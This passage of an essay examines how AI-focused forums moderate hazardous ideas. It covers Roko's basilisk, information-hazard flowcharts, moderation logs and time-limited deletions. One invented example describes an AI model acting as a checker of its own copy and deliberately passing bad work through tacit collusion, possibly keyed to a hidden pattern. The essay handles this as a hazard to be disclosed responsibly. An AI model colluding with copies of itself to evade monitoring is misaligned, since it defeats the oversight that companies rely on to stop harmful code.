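Kominers and Shapiro compared these results with the history of large platforms. Most have banned posting personal information since launch or soon after, and these bans work by removing information. Fact-checking came later, and X and Meta have dropped or greatly reduced it. This fits the theory, but Kominers and Shapiro acknowledge that fact-checking is also expensive and hard to do on a large scale.

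The moderator in Kominers and Shapiro's model can intercept every message, but a forum about AI controls only one website, so its deletions guarantee less. Its flags may achieve more, because its readers chose the site and may trust the people who run it. Kominers and Shapiro accept that a trusted moderator with special knowledge can improve outcomes by adding information, and they think newspapers avoid much of the problem for a similar reason. They also cite survey experiments in which people, including those with relatively little trust in fact-checkers, found statements less believable after seeing them flagged as false.

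Their basic model also ignores the effort needed to reach hidden material. A determined reader can follow a link to an unlisted post or decode rot13, but most readers won't bother. Deterring most readers is good enough when a hazard grows with the number of readers, but when a single reader could do the damage, a moderator needs something close to a guarantee that no one will get through.

The model fits false arguments least well. In the model, if a message contains no information about the world, deleting it removes none, so even deletion cannot guarantee a different outcome. Roko's argument told readers nothing true about a future AI, and in the model they could fear one whether or not they had seen the post. Real people rarely invent such an elaborate fear, so deleting the post without anyone noticing could have spared some of them. Kominers and Shapiro agree that when reading a message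 causes the harm, as it does here, a moderator can prevent it by changing what people see, without removing information.

### A flowchart and an invented post

Aird and Shovelain proposed a sequence of questions for people unsure whether to share information, and Nonlinear summarised it on the EA Forum. If the information has nothing to do with advanced technology or catastrophic risks, they need not worry. Otherwise, they consider its "potency", or how large an effect it could have, and can publish if this is low. If it is high, they consider its "counterfactual rarity", or how few other people know it or soon will, because hiding potent information makes sense only if it is also rare.

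For information that is both potent and rare, Aird and Shovelain list responses in rough order from mild to extreme. A writer can share everything, wait, reword the dangerous part, leave it out, tell only certain people, or say nothing. At the extreme end, she might watch for others close to the same discovery, or destroy her own notes. They do not say which response fits which case. Aird and Shovelain wrote the steps for people judging their own work and expected that anyone judging other people's work would have to modify them.

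Suppose Maya, a forum user, sends a moderator a half-finished draft. She argues that when a company uses one copy of an AI model to check another copy's work, the checker might deliberately let bad work through. The copies would not have to exchange messages, because each could work out what the other would do. Maya has not shown that real models can do this, but she suspects it would be much easier if the first copy hid a particular pattern in its work for the second to recognise.

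The subject is clearly advanced AI, so the moderator moves on to potency. He has to find out who uses copies of a model as checkers and what they use them for. If companies use them only to catch spelling mistakes, Maya can publish. But an engineer tells him that several companies rely on them to stop harmful code, so the idea would be potent if it worked.

The flowchart has no question about whether the idea works, because it deals with true information. The moderator should add one. He asks a researcher to try the pattern on two copies of a small model. If the pattern clearly failed, Maya could publish the whole draft with the result, although a larger model might behave differently. Suppose instead that the test is inconclusive.

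To judge rarity, he searches the published research and asks someone who works on monitoring AI systems. He checks the general argument and the pattern separately. Several papers already make the general argument, but he finds no mention of the pattern. Hiding the general argument would therefore achieve little. Maya can publish it, and companies can respond by using a different model as the checker.

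Maya leaves the pattern out because it is potent and apparently rare. The moderator checks that readers could not work it out from her examples. Maya sends it to the companies' monitoring teams, who agree that she may publish it after 90 days, or sooner if they find that it doesn't work. Starting with a small group leaves her free to tell more people later.

An argument like Roko's would be harder to handle this way, because there would be no experiment to run and no company that could fix anything. The moderator would need a few people who could look for a flaw in the argument. If they found one, publishing their refutation would probably do more good than secrecy.

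### Safeguards when moderators delete

When moderators do delete a post, they can publish a reason that does not repeat the idea. A notice might read: "We removed a post containing instructions that could help someone attack hospital computers. Three moderators agreed, and the author has the text. We will review the decision in six months." Users then learn what kind of harm the moderators feared and who made the decision. For a very unusual hazard, even naming the kind of harm may reveal too much, and the notice would have to be vaguer.

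The EA Forum's policy on personal information commits moderators to explaining any edit or removal, either in a public comment or to the person who posted it. The forum's public *Moderator Comments* page collects what moderators have written in threads, including their reasons for bans. In one comment, a moderator banning a user for trolling admitted worrying that the decision would make the forum more of an echo chamber.

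LessWrong has a public moderation log with a column for reasons, but moderators often leave it blank. Of ten deleted comments that the log showed in mid-2024, seven had no reason. The other three were a duplicate and two that their own authors had deleted. When LessWrong introduced the log, a user complained that a list of unexplained deletions gave outsiders no way to check the moderators' judgment. A moderator replied that more than 99% of deleted comments were spam, duplicates or the work of one persistent banned user. This is a good reason not to explain each deletion, but it means a controversial one would be hard to find. A separate list of comments deleted as suspected hazards would be short enough to read.

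A public moderation log can protect users against abuse whatever kind of hazard the moderators claim to have found, but a badly designed one can spread the hazard. In *Public moderation logs*, a discussion among users and developers of the forum software Discourse, one participant proposed publishing the full text of each deleted post to build trust, and another objected that a public log would take up more of the moderators' time. If a post contains a real hazard, publishing its text would defeat the purpose of deleting it. Readers could use even a title to search for the text, so each entry should give only the date, the general reason and the names of those who decided.

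Requiring more than one moderator to agree protects against one person's mistake, but a dangerous post may spread before enough moderators are available to vote. A forum could instead let any moderator hide a post for two days and require a majority to keep it hidden. In the earlier model with five moderators, this rule would briefly hide 58% of good posts but permanently remove only 3%. The EA Forum's moderators already hide some personal information immediately and restore it if they change their minds. They also recuse themselves from decisions about information that concerns them personally. LessWrong has at times given one person the final say on most matters, which is faster but offers less protection against error.

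An expiry date on a deletion makes moderators reconsider it. If Yudkowsky's ban on the basilisk had lasted six months instead of five years, LessWrong would have had to decide in January 2011 whether to renew it. By then the story had already spread to RationalWiki. Moderators could renew the deletion of a pathogen design each time with little effort. The EA Forum sets time limits on many of its user bans, often three or six months, but neither forum appears to do the same for deleted posts.

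Both forums let authors contest a removal. The EA Forum's guide to norms gives an address for anyone who thinks the moderators have removed something unnecessarily, so others can complain when an author is too embarrassed or frightened to appeal. But an appeal offers little protection if the person who made the removal also decides the appeal, so the EA Forum's unfinished plan for outside review would be an improvement.

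Moderators can also let users say publicly that they have examined a deleted idea and rejected it. A user might write, "I read the argument, and it fails because nobody could predict the AI well enough", without explaining how the threat was supposed to work. Frightened readers would know that somebody had checked the idea, and outsiders would be less likely to assume that the whole forum believed it. Yudkowsky's topic ban prevented users from saying this on LessWrong, and neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to explicitly permit it in its rules. Moderators might reasonably forbid users to name the flaw if doing so would show someone how to repair a dangerous method, but they could still let users say they think the idea is wrong.
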